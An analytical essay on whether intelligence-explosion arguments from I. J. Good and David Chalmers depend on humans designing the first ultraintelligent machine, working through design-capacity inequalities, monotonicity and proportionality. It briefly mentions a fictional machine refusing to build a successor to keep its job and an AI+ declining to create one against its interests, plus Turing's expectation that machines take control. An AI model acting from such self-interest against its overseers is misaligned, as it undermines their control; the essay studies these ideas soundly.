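# Do singularity arguments need a first ultraintelligent machine designed by humans?

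## What did Good argue in 1965?

An intelligence explosion is a sequence in which intelligent systems create more intelligent ones until the latest far surpass human intelligence. Many writers call it the singularity, a word that also has other uses. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its usual form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of that long paper is about neural networks and the physical basis of meaning, but in one paragraph near the start Good argues that if a machine were far cleverer than any human, it could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

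In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's paragraph and added a condition that Good had not written down. In Chalmers's version, the machine can design something more intelligent than itself "if it is itself designed by humans". The human-designer premise is the claim that humans do design the first such machine. Chalmers himself lists routes to machine intelligence that may not count as design, including artificial evolution, machine learning and the neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain, so the premise is less obvious than it can look. If the argument works only for machines that humans designed, a machine with some other origin might far surpass every human and still be unable to improve on itself. That possibility is a reason to ask whether arguments for a singularity need the premise or could rely on a weaker one.

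### The passage, clause by clause

Good starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat everyone at mathematics but wrote poor prose would not qualify, because the definition covers every intellectual activity. Neither would a machine that was only slightly better than the best human at each activity, because it must far surpass them. The definition leaves open who made the machine and how.

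Good then says, without defending it, that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities. It follows that an ultraintelligent machine, which by definition far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, far surpasses them at designing machines. He needs no evidence that cleverness and engineering skill go together, because a machine that was brilliant at everything except engineering would not count as ultraintelligent.

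Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". This could mean machines better than any that humans design, or machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. Good does not specify which in the paragraph, but the explosion that follows requires the second meaning. The machine's origin may matter in the step from the first meaning to the second.

Good then moves from what the machine could do to what would happen, saying that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur. He considers one way a capable machine might fail to act, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answers that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. The series of ever better machines could therefore be a single machine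 at successive stages. He does not estimate the speed or duration of the process.

Good concludes that human intelligence "would be left far behind". This is a comparison of abilities and does not by itself imply anything about jobs or survival. He also concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The word "need" means that people could go on inventing but would no longer have to.

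Good's sentence about the last invention ends with the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that people who quote the paragraph almost always drop these words. Chalmers, for example, puts a full stop after "need ever make". In the paper's conclusions, Good himself repeats the claim without the proviso, and gives the coming explosion as the reason the machine would be the last invention. Barrat finds that most discussions also omit the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

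### Who designs which machine

Good does not mention a human designer in his famous paragraph on the intelligence explosion. He gives humans the job of designing the first machine in the introduction, where he says that to do so "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought". A few lines later he writes, "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", and declines to guess what principles they will use, "but probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". This division of work is a forecast, and Good never cites it as a reason in the paragraph on the explosion.

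The paper also uses a fairly loose notion of design. Good promises no blueprint for the machine, which he expects to be a vast artificial neural network that learns from experience by positive and negative reinforcement. Instructing it would therefore resemble instructing a child. People would choose the parameters and the general "design philosophy" by successive approximation, and the network would learn the meanings of words largely by itself. In this sense, people could design the machine without having worked out much of what it would come to know.

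The paper's argument about cost also assumes human designers. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agrees that a machine capable of only ordinary intellectual work would be uneconomical. But he thinks it "fairly probable" that, if people could build one, they could get ultraintelligence "at double the cost". Bowden had considered only the less capable machine and had overlooked the intelligence explosion that the more expensive one would set off.

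Good gave no calculation for the factor of two. It is the extra cost of going from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence, which the same human engineers achieve by spending twice as much, without any help from the intelligence explosion. That cost looks small compared with what Good thought was at stake. He took from an economist, C. F. Carter, the estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times that, but warned that the value might be positive or negative. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, about 100 million pounds.

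### Earlier versions

The 1965 paragraph refers to three earlier texts by Good. The first, *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), contains little more than a remark on the subject. In reviewing a book on calculating machines by D. R. Hartree, Good suggested that a machine would probably cross the threshold from intellectual inferior to intellectual superior of a man if it could do its own programming. This already links surpassing humans to a machine's work on machines, but it doesn't describe a series of successively better machines.

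Good had already described machines designing better machines in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He wrote that once there is a machine that is "good enough", perhaps at a cost of $100,000,000, people can set it to design "an even better machine". At that point, he argued, an "explosion" will clearly occur. Machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer have to work. Good thought that whether this leads to Utopia or extermination depends on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) credits Good's text with first describing what Good later called the intelligence explosion. He lists it after a 1951 text in which Alan Turing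 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control.

Unlike the 1965 paragraph, the lecture also gives a reason to expect a sudden change. Good thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

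In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short 1962 essay for a general audience, Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution spent billions of years on the human baby but only about a million of them on human forms. At many times the expense, one could probably then build the equivalent of a baby, and with "a further small percentage increase in cost" the equivalent of the baby Newton, or better. After some education, the machine could design a larger and far more economical successor. This is an earlier and more optimistic version of the double-cost claim, as the small percentage increase became a doubling by 1965.

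In this essay, Good is describing an explosion in science. He explains in a note that by "explosive" he means far faster than has ever occurred in any science, and adds that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He also raises the possibility, absent from the 1965 paragraph, that machine intelligence has a ceiling. In that case, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with specially bred men and women. He thinks it "odds on" that there is no ceiling, but adds that one might exist only until those artificially bred geniuses attacked the problem.

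Good's predicted dates varied. In the lecture, he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In the essay, he guessed 1978. In the 1965 paper, he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

The main novelty in 1965 was Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. In the earlier lecture, he had to assume a machine good enough to design a better one, and his argument depended mostly on that assumption. Under the 1965 definition, the machine's superiority as a designer follows without a separate assumption, which makes the later version look much more like a proof.

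### Levels of intelligence and the capacity to design

Let q(x) be the intelligence level of a system x, which may be a person or a machine. Let d(x) be the intelligence level of the most intelligent machine that x could design.

How well an agent performs a task (q) can differ from how well the best agent it can design performs that task (d), as checkers shows. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. To use invented numbers on a scale for checkers alone, suppose a programmer plays at level 50 and writes a program that reaches level 60. Then q(programmer) = 50 and q(program) = 60, but d(programmer) is at least 60, so her own playing skill did not limit what she could design. The program plays better than she does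 but cannot write a checkers program of any kind, so its d is zero or undefined.

A value for d(x) also assumes a fixed amount of time and money. Suppose that with a budget C, the most intelligent machine humans could design has ordinary human intelligence. Good's double-cost claim is a guess that with a budget of 2C, their d would reach the level of ultraintelligence. The increase in d would come from the extra money, not from any increase in the designers' intelligence. Comparing two designers by their values of d is therefore fair only if both get the same resources.

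A larger simplification is that q places every system on one scale. Good's definition needs no scale, because it requires the machine to far surpass humans at each intellectual activity. But "even better machines" requires comparing machines with each other, and comparing them activity by activity may not show which is better. If one machine is better at physics and another at translation, neither surpasses the other at everything, and q can compare them only by assuming that a single number is enough.

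Chalmers also assumes a single scale of intelligence, and calls this a simplifying assumption. He notes that there may be no single property worth calling intelligence, or that there may be one among humans that does not extend to arbitrary machines. To avoid these problems, he replaces intelligence with a particular ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of that ability, such as programming skill, and then asks which other abilities increase with it. He also separates speed from intelligence, so a mind that runs a thousand times faster but is otherwise unchanged is not more intelligent. This report keeps the single scale for convenience, but its numbers are only as meaningful as the assumption behind them.

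Chalmers uses three labels for levels of machine intelligence. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is far beyond the human level. He suggests "far" could mean at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The level at which AI++ begins depends on whether distance on the intelligence scale means a difference or a ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mouse has a level of 1 and the most intelligent human a level of 100. If distance is a difference, the gap is 99 and AI++ begins at 199. If it is a ratio, the human is at 100 times the mouse's level and AI++ begins at 10,000.

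An ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense is certainly AI+, because it surpasses every human. Whether it is already AI++ depends on how large a gap one reads into his words "far surpass". Chalmers starts the explosion with a less capable machine, one merely more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and uses Good's reasoning to support the step from there to AI++.

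## Does Good's argument need a human designer?

Good's definition makes an ultraintelligent machine a better designer than humans, but an intelligence explosion requires the machine to be able to design a machine better than itself. The definition doesn't establish that it can, because it compares the machine only with humans as designers.

Even the best designer may be unable to make anything as intelligent as itself. In 1965, human engineers were far better at designing machines than any other creature, yet no machine they could build came near human intelligence. An ultraintelligent machine might be in the same position. It would design machines that no human could have designed, but they would all be less intelligent than itself. Those machines might be very useful, but they would not produce an intelligence explosion.

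### How a human designer closes the gap

Chalmers gets from the first inequality to the second just after he quotes Good. A machine more intelligent than humans, he reasons, will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the machine itself, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. He spells the inference out no further, but it takes only three lines:

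1. Humans designed M, so the most intelligent machine they can design is at least as intelligent as M: d(H) ≥ q(M).
2. M is a better designer of intelligent machines than humans are: d(M) > d(H).
3. Therefore d(M) > q(M), and M can design a machine more intelligent than itself.

The human designer matters only in line 1, which puts M's intelligence at or below the limit of what humans can design. Line 2 puts the limit of what M can design above that human limit. Line 1 includes "at least" because M may not be the most intelligent machine humans could have designed. If humans could have reached a level of 120 but stopped at 110, M can design a machine above 120, which is more than 10 above its own level.

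M's advantage over its designers can be very small. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay sceptical of runaway self-improvement, starts from an AI that is only "slightly better than us at AI design". It reasons that since this AI is better at the task than "its human creators", it should be able to design an AI better than itself. The word "creators" implicitly introduces Chalmers's condition. The essay accepts this step but argues that later improvements could still peter out.

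The derivation also shows a mistake in an argument against the singularity by the writer Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence might rise with the square of its level. In that case, he claimed, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. If the team has a level of 1 and the AI a level of 2, the new AI would have a level of 1.4. The AI would then design a less intelligent machine than the team did, despite being more intelligent than the team.

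Naam's own assumption gives a different answer. If a designer with twice the intelligence can do twice the work in the same time, and difficulty rises with the square of the level, the achievable level rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The new AI would have a level of about 2.8, which is 41% above its designer's level of 2. Dividing by √2 instead of multiplying gives Naam's 70%. On these assumptions, every machine in the series can design a more intelligent one, but Naam could still be right that there is no runaway, because the levels go 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and approach 4 without reaching it.

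The argument does not show that a machine that merely equals its designers could design a better one. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, considers humans who can create an artificial mind equal to their own. By assumption, that mind could create another of the same level, but Hall points out that it does not follow that either the humans or the AI could improve themselves without limit. If d(M) = d(H), then line 1 gives only d(M) ≥ q(M), so M can design a machine as good as itself, but whether it can design a better one remains open.

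### Skill, time and money

Because d depends on time and money, the two premises must assume the same amount of each. If humans took thirty years and a vast sum of money to design M, line 2 must compare M with humans who have that much time and money. With those resources, a machine could be a better designer than people and still be unable to improve on itself in a week on a small budget.

Speed would make up part of the difference. Hall used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to project that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a human on hardware of the same cost. At that rate, thirty years of human thinking would take about eleven days. Faster thinking would not speed up factory construction or experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

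Good's definition is also about skill, whereas d measures results. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding objects to arguments that treat human software engineers as the main bottleneck in building more capable machines. He argues that even if they were, a million times as many agents writing software would soon hit other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy. If such a bottleneck limited M and its human designers to the same best result, d(M) would equal d(H) however much better M was at programming. Line 2 would then be false, even though M would still far surpass humans in design skill.

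Chalmers allows for shortages of this kind but does not think it matters much how they are classified. One can say that M has the capacity to design a better machine but circumstances prevent it, or that M lacks the capacity. He calls the line between the two blurry. But the choice affects what the derivation proves. If d ignores shortages, the conclusion is that M could design a better machine given enough chips and energy. If d includes them, the conclusion is that M can do so with the resources it has, but line 2 is harder to establish.

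### The second machine

Suppose M does design a more intelligent machine, M₂. For the explosion to continue, M₂ must also be able to design a machine more intelligent than itself. Chalmers says this follows "by similar reasoning". Half of that reasoning carries over directly, with M taking the place of humans. M designed M₂, so d(M) ≥ q(M₂).

The other half would be d(M₂) > d(M), which does not follow from Good's definition because the definition compares ultraintelligent machines only with humans. By that definition, M and M₂ are both far better designers than any person, but M₂ might be more intelligent than M overall and still be worse at designing machines. Similarly, Samuel's checkers program played checkers better than Samuel but could not write programs.

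Monotonicity, the assumption that a more intelligent system is also a better designer of intelligent systems, rules this out. M₂ is more intelligent than M, so d(M₂) > d(M). Since d(M) ≥ q(M₂), d(M₂) > q(M₂), and M₂ can design a more intelligent M₃. The same reasoning applies to M₃ and each machine after it. The argument uses human designers only to show that M can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and after that each machine designs the next.

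Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine means he doesn't need monotonicity until the second machine. Chalmers needs it from the start, because he infers from an AI+'s greater intelligence that it will be better than humans at designing machines.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, regards the repetition as implicit in Good's paragraph. In his reading, each system is better than the one before at intellectual activities, including AI research, and so should produce a still more capable successor. This restates monotonicity. Ord does not bring in a human designer or give a separate reason why the first machine should be able to produce a machine more capable than itself.

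Monotonicity determines which of two designers is better but not by how much, so each machine in a series can be better than the last while the total improvement stays small. Several critics have focused on this weakness. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported well enough. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, quotes Good's "even better machines" and raises the possibility that designing them is like computer chess, where playing strength rose linearly for more than thirty years while computing capacity grew exponentially. Both objections would apply even if humans designed the first machine.

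### Any weaker designer will do

The derivation does not depend on the designers being human. Let W be any designer, such as a person, a company, another machine or an engineer from another planet. If W designed M, then d(W) ≥ q(M). If M is a better designer than W, then d(M) > d(W). Together these give d(M) > q(M). The weaker-designer condition is that M was designed by a worse designer than itself. The human-designer premise is one way of meeting this condition, provided that M surpasses humans as a designer. W need only be weaker at design, and could be better than M at everything else.

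A designer that is better than the machine it designs does not help Good's argument. Suppose that a machine with a design capacity of 300 makes an assistant with an intelligence level of 200 and a design capacity of 160. Although the machine planned every part of the assistant, the assistant cannot design anything more intelligent than itself. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing sub-agents. Each is significantly more intelligent than the last, but the master deliberately keeps all of them less intelligent than itself.

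Alexander also argues that, under certain assumptions, a designer cannot make anything more intelligent than itself. If he is right and the assumptions hold, the weaker-designer condition will be hard to satisfy. His argument begins with a measure of intelligence based on ordinals, which continue the count past the whole numbers to ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Computer programs can stand for ordinals, with each program standing for the smallest ordinal greater than those of the programs it prints. A program that stops at once stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the programs for all the whole numbers stands for ω. Alexander takes all the programs that an agent knows stand for ordinals, and sets the agent's intelligence level at the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs.

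Suppose that agent A knows the code of agent B and knows that everything B claims to know is true. A can write a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal. Because A knows that B is right about those programs, A knows that the new program also stands for an ordinal. That ordinal is greater than any for which B knows a program, so A has a higher intelligence level than B.

Alexander thinks that designers would normally be in A's position. A designer presumably knows the machine's code, and a designer who wants the machine to be highly intelligent will make sure that it doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. He cites Kurt Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". On this view, if humans designed M, then M is less intelligent than humans and is not ultraintelligent, so Chalmers's condition could never be true of the machine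 he applies it to. Another of Alexander's results, which does not depend on his measure of intelligence, is that there can be no infinite series of such agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next.

However, Alexander's theorem is about agents that have had unlimited time to think, cut off from the outside world, which limits what it implies for Good and Chalmers. With unlimited time, a checkers programmer could work out by hand every move her program would make, and so play at least as well as it does. In a real game she has minutes, and the program can beat her even though she knows every line of its code. Good and Chalmers compare what people and machines can do in limited time, and under that limit a designer can know exactly how a machine works and still be much worse than it at the task.

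Another demanding assumption is that the designer knows the machine is truthful. A designer who has tested a machine thoroughly and found no errors has good evidence of this, but may not have the knowledge the theorem requires. Alexander himself describes another way to avoid the theorem's limit, in which two designers each write part of a machine's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither knows all the code, so the theorem does not prevent the machine from being more intelligent than both. He concludes only that sufficiently advanced machines would not make an intelligence explosion "a foregone conclusion".

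### Designed by humans, or within human capacity

The weaker-designer condition is still stronger than the derivation needs, because it concerns how the machine came about. The inequality d(H) ≥ q(M) means that humans can design a machine as intelligent as M. This is true if humans designed M, but it could also be true if they had no part in designing it. Chalmers later defines a quantity like d for an arbitrary ability as the highest level that a system "has the capacity to create", which does not require the system to have created anything.

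Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine N has an intelligence level of 115 and that nobody designed it. Humans have a design capacity of 120, so they could have designed a machine as intelligent as N. If N is a better designer than humans, its design capacity is above 120, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. Chalmers's conclusion would therefore still follow if his condition were weakened to "if humans could have designed a machine at least as intelligent". Any other designer weaker than N could again take the place of humans.

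The weaker condition covers more machines but is harder to check. Knowing that humans designed M is enough to know that they were able to. Checking N requires estimating what humans could have designed, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

It also matters which humans we mean. People a century from now may be able to design machines that nobody can design today. Counting their knowledge as part of human capacity makes it more likely that humans could have matched N, but less likely that N is the better designer, because N must now surpass those better-informed humans. Replacing a single engineer with a large team has the same effects. A defender of the argument cannot use the most capable humans to show that N is within human reach and then compare N with less capable ones.

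### Two machines that surpass humans

The table gives invented numbers for humans and two machines. Humans designed M, and nobody designed E.

| System | Intelligence level, q | Design capacity, d | Can it design its superior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (H) | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| M, which humans designed | 120 | 150 | Yes |
| E, which nobody designed | 200 | 160 | No |

Both machines are better designers than humans, so both can design "even better machines" in the sense that Good's definition supports. E is the better designer and by far the more intelligent. But M, at level 120, can design a machine at level 150, while the best machine E can design is 40 points below E itself. The derivation does not apply to E, because humans can design machines only up to level 120, and nothing in the table with a lower design capacity than E's can design a machine at E's level of 200. E's intelligence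 is part of the difficulty, because a successor would have to exceed it.

Chimpanzees are in a position like E's, though at a much lower level. Hall remarks that they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. Evolution gave them their intelligence without giving them the ability to design anything that matches it. They are not an example of E, because they don't surpass humans at anything relevant here, but they do show that an intelligent system may be able to design only things well below its own level.

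The numbers in the table are consistent with monotonicity, because the more intelligent system is always the better designer. But if monotonicity holds for every possible system, E's limits also restrict what M's successors can design. Suppose that M designs M₂ at a level of 150. M₂ is more intelligent than M and less intelligent than E, so its design capacity must lie between 150 and 160. M₃ must therefore be below 160, which is still less intelligent than E, so its design capacity is also below 160. The same holds for every later machine in the line, so each can design a machine more intelligent than itself, but none reaches 160.

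It also follows that if the line from M could get past 200, E could improve on itself after all. Some machine in that line, itself below 200, would have to be able to design one at 200 or above. E is more intelligent than that machine, so by monotonicity E has a greater design capacity, which must be above 200. If monotonicity holds everywhere, then, a machine like E can exist only if the explosion that begins with humans would stop short of E's level.

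A defender of the explosion can avoid this ceiling by applying monotonicity only to M and its successors. Chalmers notes that his assumptions need to hold only for some type of system that humans can create and whose members can keep creating more of the same type. Under this restriction, E's low design capacity places no limit on M and its successors, and they might pass 200 while E remained unable to improve on itself. But the defender can then no longer use monotonicity to draw conclusions about E or any other machine outside that line.

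Some mathematical models cannot represent the difference between M and E. Ord studies equations in which the rate of improvement depends only on a system's present capability, so two systems with equal capability must improve at the same rate, whatever their origins. For the explosive cases, he also requires that rate to be positive at every level from the starting point upwards, which rules out a system stuck at 200. It is reasonable for Ord to assume this, since he wants to find out which kinds of growth follow from which conditions. But anyone who applies such a model to E needs a separate reason to believe that E can improve on itself at all.

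The example does not show that a machine without a designer cannot improve on itself. Let F be another machine that nobody designed, with the same intelligence level as E, 200, but a design capacity of 250. The human-designer premise is false of both machines, yet F can easily design its superior. Inferring that F cannot improve on itself because humans did not design it would be like inferring that a woman is not French because she was not born in Paris. If the premise is false, Chalmers's reason for expecting the machine to improve on itself no longer applies, and we would need another reason, based for example on how well the machine designs or whether people can improve the method that produced it.

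## Do the other arguments for a singularity need a human designer?

Besides relying on Good's paragraph, Chalmers gives an induction over a series of machines and a more abstract argument about any ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of that ability. Other writers argue from the speed of computers, from the long acceleration of technology, or from research that makes later research faster. Few of these arguments mention a human designer, but most assume something about where the first machine came from or what people can make.

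### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. The creator can be "human or artificial", so AI₀ may be a person despite the label. The gap in intelligence between the two is δ, and one system is significantly more intelligent than another if the gap between them is at least δ. He then defines each later machine, AI₂, AI₃ and so on, as one that its predecessor created and that is significantly more intelligent than that predecessor. The argument has three premises:

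1. If there is an AI+, then there is an AI₁.
2. If one machine in the series exists, then, absent defeaters, the next will exist too.
3. If the series continues without end, there will be AI++.

So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, unless there are defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build a successor.

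Chalmers says premise 1 is true by definition, but the definition presupposes that the first AI+ has a creator and that the creator is less intelligent than it. The second presupposition usually follows. A machine creator cannot have been an AI+, because AI₁ is the first, and an ordinary human is less intelligent than any AI+. A person with a purely biological enhancement might be an exception, because Chalmers measures AI+ against present-day humans and does not commit himself to counting such a person as artificial. That person could be more intelligent than the first AI+ and still create it, which would make δ negative and prevent the induction from starting.

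A machine that evolved might have no creator. In a footnote, Chalmers considers whether evolution, through reproduction, variation and natural selection, counts as less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. He reserves "creation" for "a more direct mechanism". An AI+ that arose by evolution alone would therefore have no AI₀, and premise 1 would be false of it.

The creator matters because Chalmers supports premise 2 with the claim that a machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator can. For AI₁, this means d(AI₁) ≥ d(AI₀) + δ. Since AI₀ created AI₁, d(AI₀) ≥ q(AI₁). Together these give d(AI₁) ≥ q(AI₁) + δ, so AI₁ can create a machine at least δ above itself. This is the one-step derivation with a minimum step size. AI₀ can be human, but any other creator significantly less intelligent than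 AI₁ would also work.

In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers recounts a parody that a teacher in a Berkeley audience suggested. It defines a superteacher as "a teacher who we teach to surpass the teaching activities of any existing teacher", and concludes that there will be a teaching explosion. Because the definition specifies that we teach the superteacher, nobody can object that some superteachers taught themselves. But this also makes it less clear that there will ever be a superteacher, and Chalmers doubts that any simple extension of ordinary teacher training would produce one. Adding "designed by humans" to the definition of an ultraintelligent machine would likewise make the inference safer, but make it harder to defend the claim that such a machine will exist.

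### An ability that amplifies itself

Chalmers's second argument replaces intelligence with a particular ability G, such as programming skill. For each system x, G′(x) is the highest level of G that x can create in another system. If G is intelligence, then G equals q and G′ equals d.

Chalmers calls an ability G self-amplifying relative to x if it meets two conditions. First, x can create a system with more of G than x has, so G′(x) > G(x). Second, G′ rises at least in proportion to G among the systems "downstream" from x, which are the systems x creates, the systems those create, and so on, with more of G each time. His premise is that some such ability is self-amplifying relative to us.

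Suppose humans have programming skill of 100 and can create a system with skill of 110. That system is 1.1 times as skilled as they are, so it can create one with skill of at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. The next can reach 133, and so on. Chalmers adds that for the explosion to matter, increases in G must also raise other abilities, such as reasoning. An ability that does not rise directly with G may still rise indirectly. For example, better designers may not be happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems.

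This version requires only that humans can create something that exceeds them in G, not that they made the first ultraintelligent machine. If a machine that nobody designed appeared tomorrow, people could still start a series of their own. But the argument would not show that the undesigned machine could improve on itself, because it is not downstream from humans.

It would show this if the second condition held for every system, not only for those descended from human design. This is the most general form of the proportionality thesis, in which increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. For any system x more intelligent than humans, it gives d(x)/d(H) ≥ q(x)/q(H), which rearranges to d(x)/q(x) ≥ d(H)/q(H). In other words, the ratio of design capacity to intelligence never falls as intelligence rises. If humans can design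 a machine more intelligent than themselves, their own ratio is above 1. Every more intelligent system then also has a ratio above 1 and can design a system more intelligent than itself, whatever its origin.

So a strong enough proportionality thesis makes the human-designer premise unnecessary. This thesis is much stronger than monotonicity, as the example of the undesigned machine E shows. E had an intelligence level of 200 but could design nothing above 160. It satisfied monotonicity because it was a better designer than everything less intelligent. But it did not satisfy proportionality, because the humans in that example had an intelligence level of 100 and could design up to 120, so E would have to be able to design up to at least 240.

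Chalmers restricts the thesis to one class of systems that humans can create, because he accepts that one might reasonably doubt it for all possible systems and all the way to infinity. The restricted thesis would apply to an undesigned machine only if the machine happened to belong to that class. A defender of the singularity can therefore make a modest claim about machines in a line that starts with humans, or a very bold one about all machines.

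### Gains that shrink

In the ratio version, Chalmers treats δ as the factor by which each machine exceeds the last. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, reaching it takes log_δ 100 generations. That is 49 generations at a constant gain of 10% (δ = 1.1) and 463 at a constant gain of 1%.

If the gains shrink, the series may never get there. Chalmers himself gives the example of a 10% increase that leads to a 5% increase, then a 2.5% increase, and so on. Starting from 1, the levels are 1.10, 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199, and they approach a limit of about 1.21, even though every machine in the endless series can create a more intelligent one.

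The AI researcher McDermott (2012) raised this as an objection to the induction in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*. Chalmers quotes him as saying that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers answers that McDermott overlooked the definitions, which require every machine in the series to exceed the last by at least δ. In the example, δ is 10% and the second machine gains only 5%, so it does not count as AI₂.

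The reply is correct, but it only moves the disagreement to premise 2. If gains shrink, the induction is still valid but premise 2 is false. Chalmers recognises this, saying that McDermott could still question the premise. McDermott also argued that no method of improving machines can be extended for ever. Chalmers replies that he uses extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, and that he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods after that.

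Whether gains shrink also depends on the scale. Suppose the levels of a series of machines double each time, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. If we replace each level q by q/(1 + q), the same machines, with unchanged abilities, have levels 0.5, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.89, and no successor ever reaches 1. Chalmers notes that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of it. He therefore wants a scale that fits our intuitive judgements of intelligence closely enough for "far greater than human" to keep its ordinary meaning. But those intuitions come mostly from people and animals, and may be a poor guide to differences between machines far above both.

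His positive case for proportionality is that a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would lead to intellectual breakthroughs, so the next increase would be well over 10%. He adds that even among humans, small differences in design capacity seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

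Thorstad objects that this example comes from one moment at the start of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. He accepts that gains may have been proportionate then, but denies that they will remain so over a long series of improvements. He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but could not have designed what he did. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all. Thorstad is right about the example, because it covers only one generation of designers, while the thesis also covers every later generation.

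Chalmers has another reply to the worry that improvement will run out. A designer who improves a machine by small steps may reach a point where every small change makes it worse, like a walker on top of a low hill who can only step down. But designers can also recognise a promising kind of system that is quite different from the current one and go straight to it, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping". This makes it less likely that a series will get stuck early, but it does not show that the gains won't shrink. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument. In his 2012 reply, he says that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regrets that none of the commentators on his paper focused on it.

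### The size of the first step

In the induction, the origin of the first AI+ also affects how fast intelligence must grow, because Chalmers sets δ by the gap between AI₁ and its creator. If the most intelligent human has a level of 100 and creates the first AI+ at 110, δ is 10%, and a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But the creator could instead be a machine at level 100, which matches the best human and so is not yet an AI+. The first AI+ could then be at 100.1, which makes δ 0.1%, and a hundredfold increase would take 4,608 generations.

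Chalmers suggests that his premise might need to hold for only about a hundred generations, if that is enough to reach superintelligence. A hundred gains of 0.1% compound to only 10.5%. For a hundredfold increase, the gains must average about 4.7%. The words "human or artificial" therefore make premise 1 easier to satisfy, but they can also make premise 2 a much weaker claim, which leaves the argument much further from its conclusion.

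A human creator does not guarantee a large step either, since people might also make a first AI+ that only just qualifies. Later gains could be larger, because δ is a minimum. Chalmers also allows AI₁ to be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator if there is no sharp boundary between AI+ and lesser machines, so a defender could start from a later pair of machines with a larger gap between them. This helps only if such a pair exists, and if people and machines improve AI in a long run of tiny steps, the induction gives no reason to expect larger steps.

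### Machines that could but do not

A machine that can create a more intelligent one may not do so. Chalmers calls the things that could stop it "defeaters". Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money. Others are motivational, in which people or machines do not want to create a successor or actively prevent it. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because then "absent defeaters, there will be a singularity" would be nearly trivial. If successors cannot exist, or nobody can design them, the argument fails.

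Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. An AI+ might not want to create a successor because people designed it not to. People can do this only if they have some control over how the machine turns out, so its origin matters here for a reason unrelated to its abilities. Whoever designed it, an AI+ might also be intelligent enough to see that a successor would be against its interests.

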